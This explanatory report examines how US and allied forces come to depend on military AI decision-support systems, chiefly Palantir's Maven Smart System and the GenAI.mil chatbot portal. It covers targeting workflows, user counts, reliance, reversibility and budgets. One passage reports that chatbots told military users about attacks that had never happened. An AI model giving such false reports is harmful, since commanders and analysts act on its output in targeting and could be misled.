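# Dependence on military AI decision-support systems and the difficulty of withdrawing them

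## What are these systems, and what does it mean to depend on one?

A military AI decision-support system is software that gathers, ranks or recommends information for a human who makes the decision. Armed forces use such systems to analyse intelligence, plan operations, manage supplies and choose targets. The best known is the Maven Smart System (MSS), a command-and-control platform from the US software company Palantir. Its users include all eleven US combatant commands, the joint headquarters that direct American operations by region or function. NATO has its own version.

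MSS grew out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon founded in 2017 to bring AI to its fighting units. The project first used AI to find objects in drone video that analysts had no time to watch. Drew Cukor, a Marine colonel, led the project, and Palantir built the platform after Google, an early partner, withdrew in 2018. "Maven" is still the name of the wider programme, but officials and reporters often use it for MSS alone.

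In 2026 the Pentagon ordered the removal of Claude, a large language model from Anthropic, from its systems, and the difficulty of removing such software became a practical problem. The difficulty depends on which part of the system must be removed and what people have come to need from it.

### From a sensor to a strike

*What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Washington think tank CSIS, draws on unpublished Palantir documentation, public demonstrations and press reporting. Readers can use it to follow one object, such as a truck-mounted missile launcher, through the system.

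The launcher first appears in a sensor feed. MSS takes in drone video, satellite images, radar, signals intelligence and documents. In 2024, the version at Central Command, the headquarters for the Middle East, drew on 179 data sources. A computer-vision model, a program trained to recognise kinds of object in images, draws a yellow box around the shape it classes as a launcher. An analyst then confirms or rejects the label.

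The platform places the detection on a shared map, alongside the positions of friendly forces and reports from other sources about the same spot. Before MSS, analysts might have had to consult several disconnected systems, including printouts from terminals in different locations. Cukor estimates that people then spent 97 per cent of their time gathering the data and 3 per cent analysing it.

Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, publicly demonstrated the next steps in March 2026 (DefenseScoop, *DOD components face ‘aggressive’ timeline for Maven Smart System transition*). With a few mouse clicks, the user turns the object on the map into a formal detection and moves it into a workflow, a series of partly automated steps. The US Army's 18th Airborne Corps refined MSS in exercises called Scarlet Dragon. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024) reports that soldiers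 in these exercises practised identifying and locating potential targets, filtering them down to the lawful ones, setting priorities and assigning each to a firing unit.

A large language model, which is trained on very large amounts of text and can answer questions and write, may help at several of these points. An analyst can ask it questions in ordinary language or have it work through uploaded documents. Sean Batir, a former chief technology officer for Maven at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, has said that such a model can also take in thousands of detections from the vision models and find patterns in them over time. Katrina Manson, a Bloomberg reporter who wrote a book on Project Maven, told the US radio programme Fresh Air (2026) that Claude could help with everything "short of sign-off" on a target. She had also met people in the military who were frustrated with chatbots,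 sometimes because the chatbots reported attacks that had never happened.

A recommendation algorithm then proposes and ranks the available means of attack, which the user can compare by time to strike, distance and fuel. A human selects one, orders the strike, and then watches the effect through the same sensor feeds. Stanley said that staff used to do all this in eight or nine systems, moving detections from one to another by hand.

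Most of this information comes from Palantir, which sells the system, and the Pentagon, which buys it. A former senior defence official told DefenseScoop that Stanley's demonstration was an "extended Palantir commercial" that did not show the platform's full scope, and Pentagon spokespersons declined to discuss the commands' use of MSS. Defense One's *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app* (2026) lists growing uses that have little to do with strikes, including logistics, force readiness, supply chains and budget data. A force could well come to depend on MSS for administrative work before it depends on it for targeting.

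### Support and autonomy

US policy on autonomous weapons rests on the Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It defines an autonomous weapon system as one that "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator", as reported in DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023). The definition includes a weapon that an operator can watch and override, if the weapon needs no further input to select and attack a target.

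The Congressional Research Service (2026) notes that the directive's categories depend mainly on the operator's role in selecting and engaging targets, and much less on how advanced the technology is. Under the American directive, MSS is a support system as long as a person chooses the target and orders the attack, however sophisticated its models become. International forums have no agreed definition.

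In *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare* (Hendrix, 2026), Manson says that military leaders often promise there will always be a human in the loop. The policy is looser. In the words of the Department of War (the Pentagon), weapon designs must allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". In Manson's own reporting from 2023 and 2024, the developers of MSS counted six points in their decision cycle at which a human took part. Computers were replacing people at three of them, and at one the human role was becoming supervisory, though the commander still made the final decision to strike.

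Some people inside and outside the services disagree with where the line between decision-support systems and weapon systems is drawn. According to The Cipher Brief's *Guns Don't Kill People and Neither Do Robots Yet*, a Navy officer whom Manson interviewed wanted soldiers to train on Maven as if it were a weapon system. The reviewer agreed about the training but denied that this makes Maven a weapon system. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* goes further and argues for treating the software kill chain, the linked steps from finding a target to hitting it, as a weapon system in its own right. The definitions may change, since a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year after that.

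The legal classification of MSS as a support system does little to settle how much its users depend on it. The officer who approves a strike sees the target through the same software that proposed it, and the classification is the same whether the officer relies on that software heavily or hardly at all.

### Layers

An installation of MSS has several layers, and an organisation can change or lose one of them while the others stay in place. The bottom layer is the data, which includes feeds, records and imagery. The next is the platform, the lasting software that connects the feeds to maps, permissions and applications. Models run inside the platform, and users build their own workflows on top of the models. Palantir's tools for this include Maven Agent Studio, for building interactive assistants with access to an organisation's information, and Maven Logic, which lets people who do not write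 code build and release functions that run on a language model. The last layer is the people, with their training and their memory of how they did the work before.

Different parties control these layers. The Vanguard USA's *Marine Corps expands Maven Smart System to all echelons* relays an October 2026 Marine Corps message that describes MSS as a government-owned, contractor-operated commercial platform whose data and interfaces belong to the department. Stanley, in his demonstration, called it Palantir's software-as-a-service product, and the Pentagon pays for licences to use it. The two descriptions are hard to reconcile. Under either, the department would keep its data if it left Palantir, but under Stanley's it would probably lose the software that makes the data usable together. Poland plans to buy MSS and intends to keep the data under the full control of its armed forces, as Defence24's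 *Polish Armed Forces and artificial intelligence. MoD signs an agreement with Palantir* reports, but this would protect only the data layer.

The war in Ukraine showed that the layers can fail separately. When the United States began using Maven to support Ukrainian forces in 2022, Manson told Fresh Air, the vision models had been trained on imagery of the Middle East and did poorly at finding Russian tanks in snow. The system also loaded slowly, often with delays of eight seconds, because data crossed the Atlantic as many as four times. Engineers collected pictures of Russian equipment and retrained the models. To address the delays, which had nothing to do with AI, they had to work on the network.

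### Three kinds of dependence

"Dependence" on such a system may mean the operator's dependence on its output, the institution's dependence on having it, or the buyer's dependence on the seller, and each can exist without the others.

An operator depends on a system's output when he acts on it without being able to judge it for himself. American staff using Maven passed "points of interest" to the Ukrainians, sometimes over the messaging app Signal and sometimes on printed paper. In some cases the Ukrainians' own information showed only a truck, but the Americans asked them to trust the US finding and hit it, and the target turned out to be a mobile missile launcher. The Ukrainians who fired relied completely on the output, although they did not use the system themselves and their army did not need a Palantir licence to receive the information. Their trust was well placed, which separates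 this dependence from automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output when other evidence should lead a person to reject it.

Institutional reliance means that an organisation can no longer do a task to the required standard and speed without the system. It does not require anyone to trust the AI's advice. *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide* (Terrill, 2026) reports that the Marine Corps has replaced its manual process for filing situation reports with a Maven application. Marines can file these reports without following any machine recommendations, but if the manual process falls out of use, the corps cannot report properly when the application is down. The replacement alone does not prove that the corps has reached this point, since marines who remember the manual process could revive it.

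The buyer depends on the supplier because of contracts, security approvals and the lack of an alternative. Emil Michael, the under secretary of defense for research and engineering, said in 2026 that his department had been "single-threaded on one vendor" for AI. Anthropic's was the only language model available to MSS, and Michael explained that he could not simply turn on others because fitting a model into classified networks takes a lot of work. The department would still have depended on Anthropic even if every analyst had checked every summary and could have written it unaided. A buyer can also depend on a system that its users are not fully satisfied with. In 2023, a senior commander who worked with MSS graded it C-plus.

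European governments also worry about depending on a foreign supplier that might cut them off. In October 2026 Ukraine reported that restrictions on Starshield, a military satellite service that uses SpaceX's Starlink satellites, had stopped its terminals from working on fast-moving platforms. *Palantir says it cannot shut off NATO AI system* (Gray, 2026) reported that Palantir then assured Europeans that NATO's system has no "kill switch". This is the company's own assurance, and it concerns sudden shutdown. A customer can also lose the use of a system more slowly, if its licence lapses or updates stop.

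### Reversibility

Reversibility is how fully, how fast and at what cost an organisation can undo a deployment. An early Project Maven deployment in Somalia was almost perfectly reversible. The project sent its first algorithms to analysts there who were watching drone video. The detections flickered on and off because the software judged each frame separately, and it marked far too many things. The analysts found this distracting and, as Manson told Hendrix, very quickly stopped using the software. They lost nothing, because the algorithms had only added to their work and they went on watching video as before.

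Four measures show how far a later system has moved from that position. One is the time to remove it, which usually includes the time to bring in a successor. A successor needs authority to operate, the security approval for use on military networks. Defense One reported that Stanley told a conference in September 2026 that the path from a public call for proposals to that approval "could be 18 months". A product that already has the approval could be in place much sooner.

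The cost of withdrawing is harder to estimate from published figures. The Pentagon's contract with Palantir for MSS began in May 2024 with a ceiling of $480 million, and a year later officials raised it to nearly $1.3 billion through 2029. These ceilings limit what the department may spend on having the system. Leaving it would involve other costs, such as paying for a second set of licences while the old and new systems run side by side, retraining staff, and rebuilding workflows.

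The third measure is the performance lost in the meantime. Probasco reports that the 18th Airborne Corps, with MSS and about 20 people, matched the 2003 Iraq war's targeting cell of more than 2,000. This suggests that a corps without MSS would need far more people or have to accept fewer and slower decisions. The comparison is between an exercise and a real war, so the hundred-to-one ratio is a rough indication at best.

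The last measure is what may be impossible to recover. Stanley said that MSS had already replaced "six, eight, ten" older systems for analysing data. Once the Pentagon has switched such systems off and the people who maintained them have moved on, it cannot count on restarting them. Nor can it count on recovering skills that nobody has practised for years. The measures also conflict with each other. An order to switch MSS off tomorrow would do very well on time but very badly on lost performance.

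These measures depend on what the organisation is trying to undo. Replacing a model leaves the data, the platform and most of the users' habits in place, although workflows written around the old model need testing with the new one. Vision models were routinely replaced during the development of MSS. At least 21 companies took part, and a contractor, ECS Federal, brought in some algorithm suppliers and dropped others while the platform stayed. Palantir likewise advertises its software as independent of any particular language model. But a platform that accepts any model may still have only one that security officials have approved, as Michael's difficulty shows.

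Replacing the platform affects much more. The feeds need new connections, administrators have to set up the permissions again, and the tools that users built with Palantir's software may not run anywhere else. Several members of the military told Manson that they would switch if something better came along, but switching would still require all of this work.

Returning to manual work means withdrawing the system without replacing it. Staff would again collect and process the data, seek permission, match munitions to targets and grant permission by hand. Probasco describes this process as full of inefficiencies and openings for error. Manual work avoids the wait for a new product's approval, but it requires more staff, who must still know the procedure, and whatever older systems the procedure relied on. A unit whose network has failed may have no other fallback.

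## How many people use them?

The more people use a system, the more work it takes to replace it or to go back to manual methods. In September 2026, a Pentagon official said the Maven Smart System had over 100,000 users. GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's general chatbot portal, had more than 1.7 million by the end of August. These figures come from officials and from Palantir, who rarely explain what they mean by a user. There appears to be no independent count for either system.

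### Maven Smart System

Until 2024, MSS was a prototype used by a limited number of operators. Albon (2024) reported in *Palantir wins contract to expand access to Project Maven AI tools* that the May 2024 contract would extend it to thousands of users at five combatant commands (Central, European, Indo-Pacific, Northern and Transportation) and give the Joint Staff access. That figure was a planned number, and no count of users from that year is public.

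In May 2025 Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, director of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, said Maven had more than 20,000 active users, more than double the number in January, according to DefenseScoop's *‘Growing demand’ sparks DOD to raise Palantir’s Maven contract*. These users worked with more than 35 software tools in three security domains, which are networks separated by classification level. The figure may therefore cover tools other than MSS, and it may count a person with accounts on two networks twice.

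James Mazol, the deputy under secretary of defense for research and engineering, told a conference on 22 September 2026: "In January of this year, we had about 50,000 people using Maven". He said the number had since risen to "over 100,000" (Harper 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*).

The growth rates below follow from these statements if Whitworth and Mazol counted users the same way and growth was steady within each period. The starting figure for 2025 is an estimate based on Whitworth's remark about doubling.

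| Period | Reported users | Doubling time | Average growth per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| January to May 2025 | roughly 10,000 to over 20,000 | under 5 months | 15% or more |
| May 2025 to January 2026 | over 20,000 to about 50,000 | about 6 months | about 12% |
| January to September 2026 | about 50,000 to over 100,000 | about 8 months | about 9% |

MSS gained more users in 2026 than in any earlier period, but its growth rate fell. Palantir has claimed that the number of users doubled every six months for more than two years. CSIS inferred from this claim and Whitworth's figure that MSS had roughly 80,000 users in 2026. Doubling every six months fits the officials' figures up to January 2026. If that rate had continued, MSS would have had about 125,000 users by late September, and Mazol would probably have given a number higher than 100,000.

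No comparable figures appear to be public for other armed forces. TVN24's *Obawy o system NATO. Producent zapewnia* reports that NATO announced its version became fully operational in June 2026, but NATO did not say how many people use it.

### GenAI.mil

GenAI.mil gives Department of War staff access to commercial chatbots for unclassified work. The Pentagon opened it in December 2025 with a version of Google's Gemini and added ChatGPT and Grok on 31 August 2026. Emil Michael says the department had just 80,000 AI users in December. The portal passed one million unique users within two months of its launch, according to the department's *GenAI.mil's Rapid Expansion Continues With OpenAI Partnership*.

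Growth then slowed. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon uses GenAI.mil to create 100K agents* (2026) reports that an official gave a figure of 1.2 million users in April. Kelley's *GenAI.mil records almost 1.7M users, plans new model additions* (2026) reports that the portal had almost 1.7 million by the beginning of July. On 31 August the Department of War stated that GenAI.mil had "onboarded over 1.7 million unique users" out of more than 3 million personnel. More than half the workforce had used it at least once, but few people had joined over the summer.

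In September, the Pentagon's top AI officer gave a much higher figure, according to *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week* (Graham, 2026). If he was counting unique people, the portal gained about 300,000 users in less than four weeks. The arrival of ChatGPT and Grok could explain such an increase, but so could a change in counting method. For instance, the September figure may count visits, or count a person once for each chatbot.

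### What counts as a user

In the loosest sense, a user is anyone allowed to use the system. OpenAI's *Bringing ChatGPT to GenAI.mil* (2026) described the portal in February as "used by 3 million civilian and military personnel", which is roughly the whole department. The department's own announcement of the same partnership gave a figure of just over a million. MeriTalk's *DOD Officials Detail Push to Make Data Ready for Mission AI* (2026) reports that the data efforts of the Pentagon's AI office "reach approximately 3 million users".

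A count of accounts is narrower, but it includes people who signed up and never came back. Mazol's figures for MSS may be counts of accounts. He spoke of people "using Maven", but also of people who want to "sign up" as quickly as they can. Licences would be an even less reliable measure, because the Pentagon arranges some before anyone needs them. An Army official said in 2025 that the department had enlarged the Maven contract "in anticipation of future demand".

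The official GenAI.mil figures mostly count people who have ever used the portal. This total can only rise, since someone who tried Gemini once in December 2025 still counts as a unique user in August 2026. Officials sometimes present it as a measure of daily activity. DefenseScoop's *1.5M people use GenAI.mil, Pentagon CTO says* (2026) quotes Michael as saying on 12 June that 1.5 million people were "using AI every day". Eleven days later, a notice from the Pentagon's AI office (CDAO, 2026) put the number who "have used" GenAI.mil at over 1.6 million. Michael had almost certainly mistaken the cumulative total for a daily one.

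The number of people who use a system in a stated period is the most informative measure of how many rely on it in their work. The Marine Corps has published one such figure for MSS. About 5,500 marines used the system in the month before a training summit in August 2026, according to Terrill. At the time, the corps' licence covered only certain commands, and only on SIPRNet, the military's network for secret information. Since 1 October every command, including the reserves, has been able to open accounts on any network it is authorised to use, so the August figure may now be too low.

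The combined total for the two systems, about 1.8 million, is a poor measure of the number of "military AI users". Some people use both systems, such as the Pentagon's GenAI task force, which builds tools on GenAI.mil and MSS for the units it works with. The GenAI.mil total is also cumulative, while nobody has said what the MSS total measures. The systems are used for different work, too. Michael said of GenAI.mil that "we're not talking about the warfighters in Central Command" but about the average employee, who might use it to write a job description. If GenAI.mil closed, this employee would have to write the description himself, whereas an analyst who lost MSS could lose the map, the sensor feeds and the link to the units that fire.

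### How often people use them, and for what

Published totals allow a rough estimate of how much people use GenAI.mil. In May 2026, CDO Magazine (2026) relayed figures from Michael's office showing 1.3 million users, more than 57 million prompts, 6.9 million uploaded documents and 870,000 sessions with AI agents (assistants set up for a particular task). That is about 44 prompts per user in the five and a half months since the launch, or about two a week. Because there were fewer agent sessions than users, at least about a third of users had never opened an agent. Staff had built 100,000 agents by late April, so the average was no more than about nine sessions per agent.

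These averages probably combine many people who tried the portal a few times with fewer who use it constantly. One intensive use is an agent that the task force built with soldiers of the 101st Airborne Division. Captain Ryan Hetrick, who leads the task force, said the agent cut a cyber workflow from 100 hours to 15, according to MeriTalk's *Army AI Tools Cut Cyber Workloads, Help Recruiters Navigate Policy*. Michael described a yearly report to Congress that took five hours of staff time instead of 200. Both men are promoting the technology, and neither example comes with an independent measurement. Jacob Glassman, a deputy assistant secretary in the research directorate, told DefenseScoop that there would not necessarily be "cold, hard metrics" for the gains. He also doubted that everyone would ever use the portal, because the department employs many mechanics.

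Some regular users find GenAI.mil limited. In *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, one official told Vincent (2026) that with a private Claude subscription he could do in 20 minutes at home what took four hours on government systems. He complained that he could not connect GenAI.mil to other software, use it in his inbox or build agents. The last complaint seems to conflict with the department's count of agents, unless he meant agents that can act in other programs. The department could probably withdraw GenAI.mil from him without disrupting his work much.

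Officials mostly publish figures on what MSS processes, and seldom on what its users do. They say it goes through about 6 million pages of text a day. Stanley said it helped US forces strike 13,000 targets in 38 days of the war with Iran, or about 340 a day. The 18th Airborne Corps' targeting cell was small, so few people may have done this work, and many of the 100,000 users may never work on targeting.

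Officials also disagree about how much MSS was used in targeting. According to Terrill, defence officials say they used it to identify and bomb more than 2,000 targets in the first 96 hours. Michael told an audience in June that a specialised group still made target lists "independent of AI", and that AI could help choose when to strike. Both statements could be true if they describe different lists or different stages of the work, but outsiders cannot tell. Vincent reports in *Pentagon appoints new Maven Smart System program director* that some sources questioned the early impact of the push to build command and control around MSS.

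### Why the numbers grew

Mazol linked the growth of MSS to the Iran war. "Then [Operation] Epic Fury kicks off", he said, and the number of users passed 100,000. But that number had grown proportionally faster in the year before the war. *Army's Combined Arms Command to integrate Maven C2 smart system* (Stenson, 2026) shows that the National Guard Bureau, which Mazol named among the organisations now receiving MSS, had people learning it on 20 February 2026, before the fighting started. The war may still have mattered, since growth might have slowed more without it. Monthly figures from before and after the first strikes would help to settle this, but the Pentagon has not released any.

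The growth in access is better documented. After the expansion under the 2024 contract, the Marine Corps gave dozens of its units access in August 2025. On 9 March 2026, Deputy Secretary Steve Feinberg signed a memo on the system's future. According to Bloomberg (2026), the department expected to expand access quickly at regional headquarters and on networks. Wider access allows use to grow but does not guarantee it. The Marine Corps' service-wide licence cannot have contributed to Mazol's figure, because it began after he spoke.

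When GenAI.mil launched, Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, wrote to the whole workforce, "I expect every member of the department to log in", and told them to make AI part of their work every day, according to Lopez's *ChatGPT, Grok Added to War Department's AI System Options*. Within two months, all but one of the military services had declared the portal their preferred AI platform, according to DefenseScoop's *5 out of 6 military branches have elevated GenAI.mil*. Glassman said that staff were "pressurized to use it" and that leaders were "cattle-driving" everything into the portal. Another official told Vincent that he had barred his team from bringing him any product they had not run through AI at least once. His staff will count as users whether or not AI improved their work. No similar order for individual soldiers to use MSS appears to be public.

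The platforms also gain users when the department moves an existing task onto them. In June 2026 its AI office transferred GAMECHANGER, a search engine for more than 50,000 defence policy documents, to GenAI.mil and ended support for the old version. Stanley expected the move to help bring in new customers. People who had relied on the search engine now had to go to GenAI.mil to use it. Similarly, anyone who files a report through the Marine Corps' situation-report application becomes a Maven user.

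Evidence of demand from units comes mainly from officials' descriptions. A defence official said in 2025 that the combatant commands had increased their use of MSS and that the department was adding capacity in response. Mazol said that "everybody wants this" once they see what it can do. Neither said how many requests there had been or which units were waiting for access. The evidence is somewhat firmer for GenAI.mil, where 50,000 people had signed up for training by June and others were on a waiting list, though some of them may have been responding to Hegseth's order.

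Glassman gave a staff shortage as another reason. The department had lost what he called "some really, really good people" through a resignation programme, while the war brought more work. When one depleted team had to produce a report for Congress, he told them to use GenAI.mil and do the best they could. A week later they told him it was their best report in five years. He did not identify the report, so outsiders cannot judge it. If the lost posts stay empty, the team may not have enough people to write the next one without GenAI.mil.

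## When does wide use become institutional reliance?

An armed force relies on MSS if it could not do its work properly without it. The number of people on MSS doubled between January and September 2026, but a user count does not measure how much of their work goes through the system, or how well they could do that work by other means.

A simple formula includes both. It is only an illustration, and the numbers that follow are invented, because the Pentagon has published no real ones:

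performance lost = share of tasks done through the system × part of that work the fallback cannot deliver

A fallback is the other system or manual method people would use if they lost the platform. Suppose 10,000 office staff do 20 per cent of their tasks on a platform, and their fallback could do 90 per cent of that work. Losing the platform would reduce their performance by 2 per cent (0.2 × 0.1). If a targeting staff of 200 does 90 per cent of its tasks on the platform, and its fallback could do only 20 per cent of that work, the loss would be 72 per cent (0.9 × 0.8).

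| Illustrative group | Share of tasks on the system | Fallback delivers | Performance lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 office staff | 20% | 90% | 2% |
| 20,000 office staff | 20% | 90% | 2% |
| 10,000 office staff, weaker fallback | 20% | 50% | 10% |
| 200 targeting staff | 90% | 20% | 72% |

Doubling the number of office staff leaves their loss at 2 per cent, but even with no new users, the loss rises to 10 per cent if their fallback weakens from 90 to 50 per cent.

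The total work lost also depends on the number of users. Losing 2 per cent of the work of 10,000 office staff is equivalent to losing the work of 200 people, while losing 72 per cent of the targeting staff's work is equivalent to losing the work of 144. But the office staff could make up their loss with a little overtime. The targeting staff could do only 28 per cent of its usual work, and the units waiting for its targets would be held up.

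The formula weights all tasks equally and assumes the fallback is available immediately. In targeting, each step depends on the one before it, so losing one can delay every later step. A staff might also need days to set up a manual procedure. The formula could therefore understate real losses.

Without published values for MSS, the evidence has to come from decisions that moved more work onto the system or weakened the fallback.

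### Old systems, small staffs and higher standards

A fallback disappears most obviously when an organisation shuts it down. Stanley's remark that MSS had replaced "six, eight, ten" systems suggests that this has happened, but he did not name them in Defense One's account of his talk. It is also unclear whether the department switched them off or staff just stopped opening them. If some still run and supply MSS with data, staff could go back to them, though awkwardly. The old version of the search engine GAMECHANGER is a clearer case, because the Pentagon no longer supports it.

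Small staffs can also weaken the fallback. The best-known evidence is the claim that the 18th Airborne Corps needed only about 20 people to match the 2003 targeting cell of more than 2,000. Probasco and her team interviewed members of the corps, Pentagon officials and contractors between June 2023 and February 2024, and watched one exercise. They did not name the people they quoted, many of whom had helped build the system and had an interest in its success. The comparison still shows that people close to the work believed a very small cell was enough.

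The result does not show that the Army cut 2,000 posts. Reliance would come later, if the Army used the result to decide how many people to train and assign. A corps with 2,000 targeting staff could carry on slowly if it lost MSS, but a corps with 20 would have too few people to do the same work by hand, even if they all remembered how.

An organisation can come to rely on a system while keeping its manual process intact, if the standard that the work must meet rises. Stanley said that commanders used to wait hours for new satellite imagery and now see it within minutes, with possible targets already marked. He thought the armed forces would have to rethink how they make decisions as a result. Probasco reports that Army leaders hoped MSS would let firing units make 1,000 good decisions in an hour, each one choosing or dismissing a target. If a cell of 20 shared this work equally, each member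 would have 72 seconds per decision. The manual process might work as well as it did in 2003 and still be far too slow for a headquarters that had planned its operations around the new pace.

The 1,000-decision goal was a hope in 2024, and no public evidence shows that a unit has met it in combat. But commanders may start to plan around faster targeting well before they reach that figure.

### Reporting by order

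The Marine Corps has gone furthest in ordering its people to work through MSS. Marine situation reports describe a unit's activities and condition for higher headquarters. Marines at each level used to write these reports as text and combine them by hand with the reports from below. Since 7 July 2026, they have had to use the Operational Data Integration Nexus (ODIN), an application inside MSS. The order, the U.S. Marine Corps' *Announcement of the Operational Data Integration Nexus (ODIN)* (2026), states that commanders "must activate their MSS licenses" and choose key staff to do the same.

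The corps had bought its service licence ten months earlier, so the instruction suggests that some commanders had not yet used it. The instruction also means that some of the roughly 5,500 marines the corps counted as users in the month before its August summit were probably using the system because they had to file a report.

In ODIN, marines enter structured data instead of prose. The application takes some data directly from official databases and uses AI to combine figures on personnel, equipment and supplies in one dashboard. The U.S. Marine Corps (2026) promised that full adoption would bring a "definitive end to manual, document-centric reporting".

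The people who read an application's results can come to rely on it while the people who fill it in remain fairly independent of it. If ODIN failed tomorrow, a battalion could still write its report in a word processor and send it by other means, losing some time but little else. The headquarters above it would lose more, because its staff would have to read dozens of separate texts to rebuild a picture that ODIN had kept up to date for them.

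The older order on what a situation report must contain is still in force, but the corps is rewriting it. If the new version describes only ODIN, units will no longer have an official manual procedure to return to.

The mandate is narrower than some news coverage suggested. Military Times' *Marines expand use of Maven with new AI operational reporting tool* (2026) reported that the new platform would also replace the manual process for after-action reviews. But under the Marine Corps' order, units still send these reviews to the Corps' training command. They send their command chronologies, the official histories of their activities, to the history division as a PDF.

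The order applied to the whole corps, including the reserves, which did not come under the service licence until 1 October. The Vanguard USA reports that officials did not immediately explain why the licence was widened. It may have been widened because units needed accounts to follow the reporting rule. If so, access grew partly because the corps relied on MSS for reporting.

### What other units use

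Wider use can increase reliance indirectly, because each command that adopts MSS gives its partners a reason to adopt it too. The U.S. Marine Corps' *Announcement of Maven Smart System Licensing for Marine Corps* (2025) said MSS had become the standard platform for coordinating strikes at several combatant commands. The Marine Corps wanted its large field formations to share information about the sea and coordinate strikes with the other services. It also thought they needed MSS to be a "viable Joint Task Force Headquarters", able to command forces from several services at once.

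If a Marine headquarters were the only one to leave MSS, it would therefore need another way to exchange maps and targets with Indo-Pacific Command. Even if its own staff and procedures were excellent, its fallback would be worse than before because its partners had moved to MSS. Each headquarters may then find it best to stay as long as the others do, even if most of them would prefer a different product. The same pressure could also help a successor, because the Marine Corps would have a strong reason to follow if the combatant commands moved to another platform together.

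Army schools are now preparing officers to use Maven. Stenson reports that the Army wants graduates to have "system parity", meaning they train on the system their units use. The Army's data academy is helping to develop a course for people who will build their own tools on Maven without writing code. This training will make the platform more useful, but it will also produce officers who have never planned an operation with anything else.

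Software companies are adapting as well. Colonel Arlon Smith directs Project Dynamis, the Marine Corps' effort to modernise command and control. He told AFCEA, an association for military communications and electronics, that many of the new companies are "Maven Smart System native", meaning their products work well with it. This is convenient for a unit that wants a new logistics tool, but a successor to the Maven Smart System would have to support these products or replace them.

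The Marine Corps also discourages duplicate purchases. Its *Announcement of Enterprise Artificial Intelligence, Data, and Software Information Resource Manual* lists MSS among the shared platforms that spare units from buying "individualized or redundant solutions". This saves money, but a unit needs a redundant tool when the main one fails. Units still have some alternatives, since the list includes other products such as the Tactical Assault Kit, a separate mapping tool.

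Allies face the same considerations. TechRadar's *Palantir signs another major government defense deal* reports that Poland will pay about $300 million over five years to give MSS to every branch of its armed forces under the name Saturn. The Polish defence minister said preparations took three years of testing, talks and exercises. European firms offer rival products, including Clarity from Germany's Helsing and HexaForce from France's Thales. A country that chose one of these would avoid depending on an American supplier, but would have to connect it to MSS to work closely with American forces.

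A force might also stop using MSS but continue to use Palantir's software. The Vanguard USA notes that this software is part of the data layer of the Army's Next Generation Command and Control, a separate system for which the defence company Anduril announced an award of up to $1.8 billion in October 2026.

### From a contract to a permanent budget

The Pentagon first paid for MSS through a limited-term contract. In May 2025, officials raised the contract's spending ceiling from $480 million to nearly $1.3 billion, but an Army official told DefenseScoop that "no acquisition decisions have been made", so the department had not yet committed to spending the extra money.

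Budget plans are a better guide to the department's intentions. MSS belongs to a programme called Mission Command Applications, which also pays for other licences, engineering and cloud computing. DefenseScoop's *DOD wants more than $2B in fiscal 2027* (2026) gives these figures for the whole programme:

| Fiscal year | Planned or requested |
|---|---|
| 2025 | over $103 million |
| 2026 | over $240 million |
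| 2027 | over $2 billion |
| 2028 to 2031 | over $1.9 billion a year |

The Pentagon's request for 2027 is about eight times the plan for 2026. It includes more than $1.5 billion to expand access to MSS, which is more than the existing contract allows through 2029. Planned spending for 2027 to 2031 totals more than $9.5 billion. These are requests and projections, and Congress can cut them.

Officials attributed the increase to MSS becoming a program of record, a defence programme with its own line in the multi-year budget and an office responsible for it. Feinberg ordered this change in his memo of 9 March 2026, writing that it would provide "stable funding and resourcing", according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026). Under the memo, officials had almost two dozen tasks to finish by the end of September. They had to move administration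 of MSS from the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency to a program office under the Pentagon's chief AI officer. The research and engineering directorate would take over security approvals, and the contracts would move to an existing Army agreement.

It is unclear whether officials met the deadline. In August, weeks before the deadline, a Pentagon official told Vincent that the department was "continuing to evaluate programmatic options" for command and control. Earlier in the year, leaders had also raised the possibility of combining MSS with another product, Edge Data Mesh, in a new platform and program of record. DefenseScoop's *Maven Smart System* page, which collects the outlet's coverage, includes an article from 20 October but no report that the transition was complete. There appears to be no public announcement of completion elsewhere.

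The label "Joint Program of Record" proves little by itself, because the Marine Corps was already using it for MSS in September 2025, six months before Feinberg's memo. By August 2026, however, MSS had much of what defines such a programme. The Pentagon had included years of funding in its plans and appointed Colonel Molly Solsbury as program director. Officials may not have finished some of the transfers, but they were clearly planning to keep the system.

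Funding can increase reliance on MSS by leading people to expect the system to last, though it does not by itself make anyone unable to work without it. A commander who believes MSS will still be there in 2031 can build a headquarters around it and has less reason to pay for an alternative. Northern Command welcomed the change for the "long-term stability" it would bring and said it would speed up and widen its own use of Maven.

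A permanent programme could also reduce reliance. Feinberg wanted rigorous testing and clear responsibility for performance, and an office with a stable budget can more easily pay for backups than a hurried prototype project can. The 2027 request includes $60 million for a browser-based command centre intended to help users with poor connections. But officials describe it as an addition to MSS, and it would receive about 4 per cent of the amount requested for expanding MSS.

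In the memo, Feinberg allowed the research and engineering directorate to change the reorganisation's deadlines if a task would "negatively impact delivery of MSS capability to the warfighter", DefenseScoop reports. This shows that he considered an interruption to the service worse than a late reorganisation, but it is weak evidence of reliance because any careful manager might do the same.

### Ordinary modernisation

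Many people would consider this normal, since organisations replace old tools with better ones, train their staff on the new ones and stop paying for the old. Stanley made a strong version of this argument in September 2026, when he called "the way we've always done it" the "most risky course of action". On this view, people who worry about losing MSS overlook the disadvantage the armed forces face every day they work without it.

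Simple arithmetic supports him. Suppose a system doubles a staff's output but fails one day in a hundred, and the staff can do nothing on that day. Over a hundred days the staff would still complete 198 days' worth of work at the old rate, instead of 100, so even complete reliance would be worthwhile.

The calculation assumes that failures are short and random, which may not be true in war. An opponent would try to disrupt the network at the start of an attack, when the staff needed it most. A dispute with a supplier could last for months. An average over a hundred days is a poor guide to whether a force can get through the worst of them.

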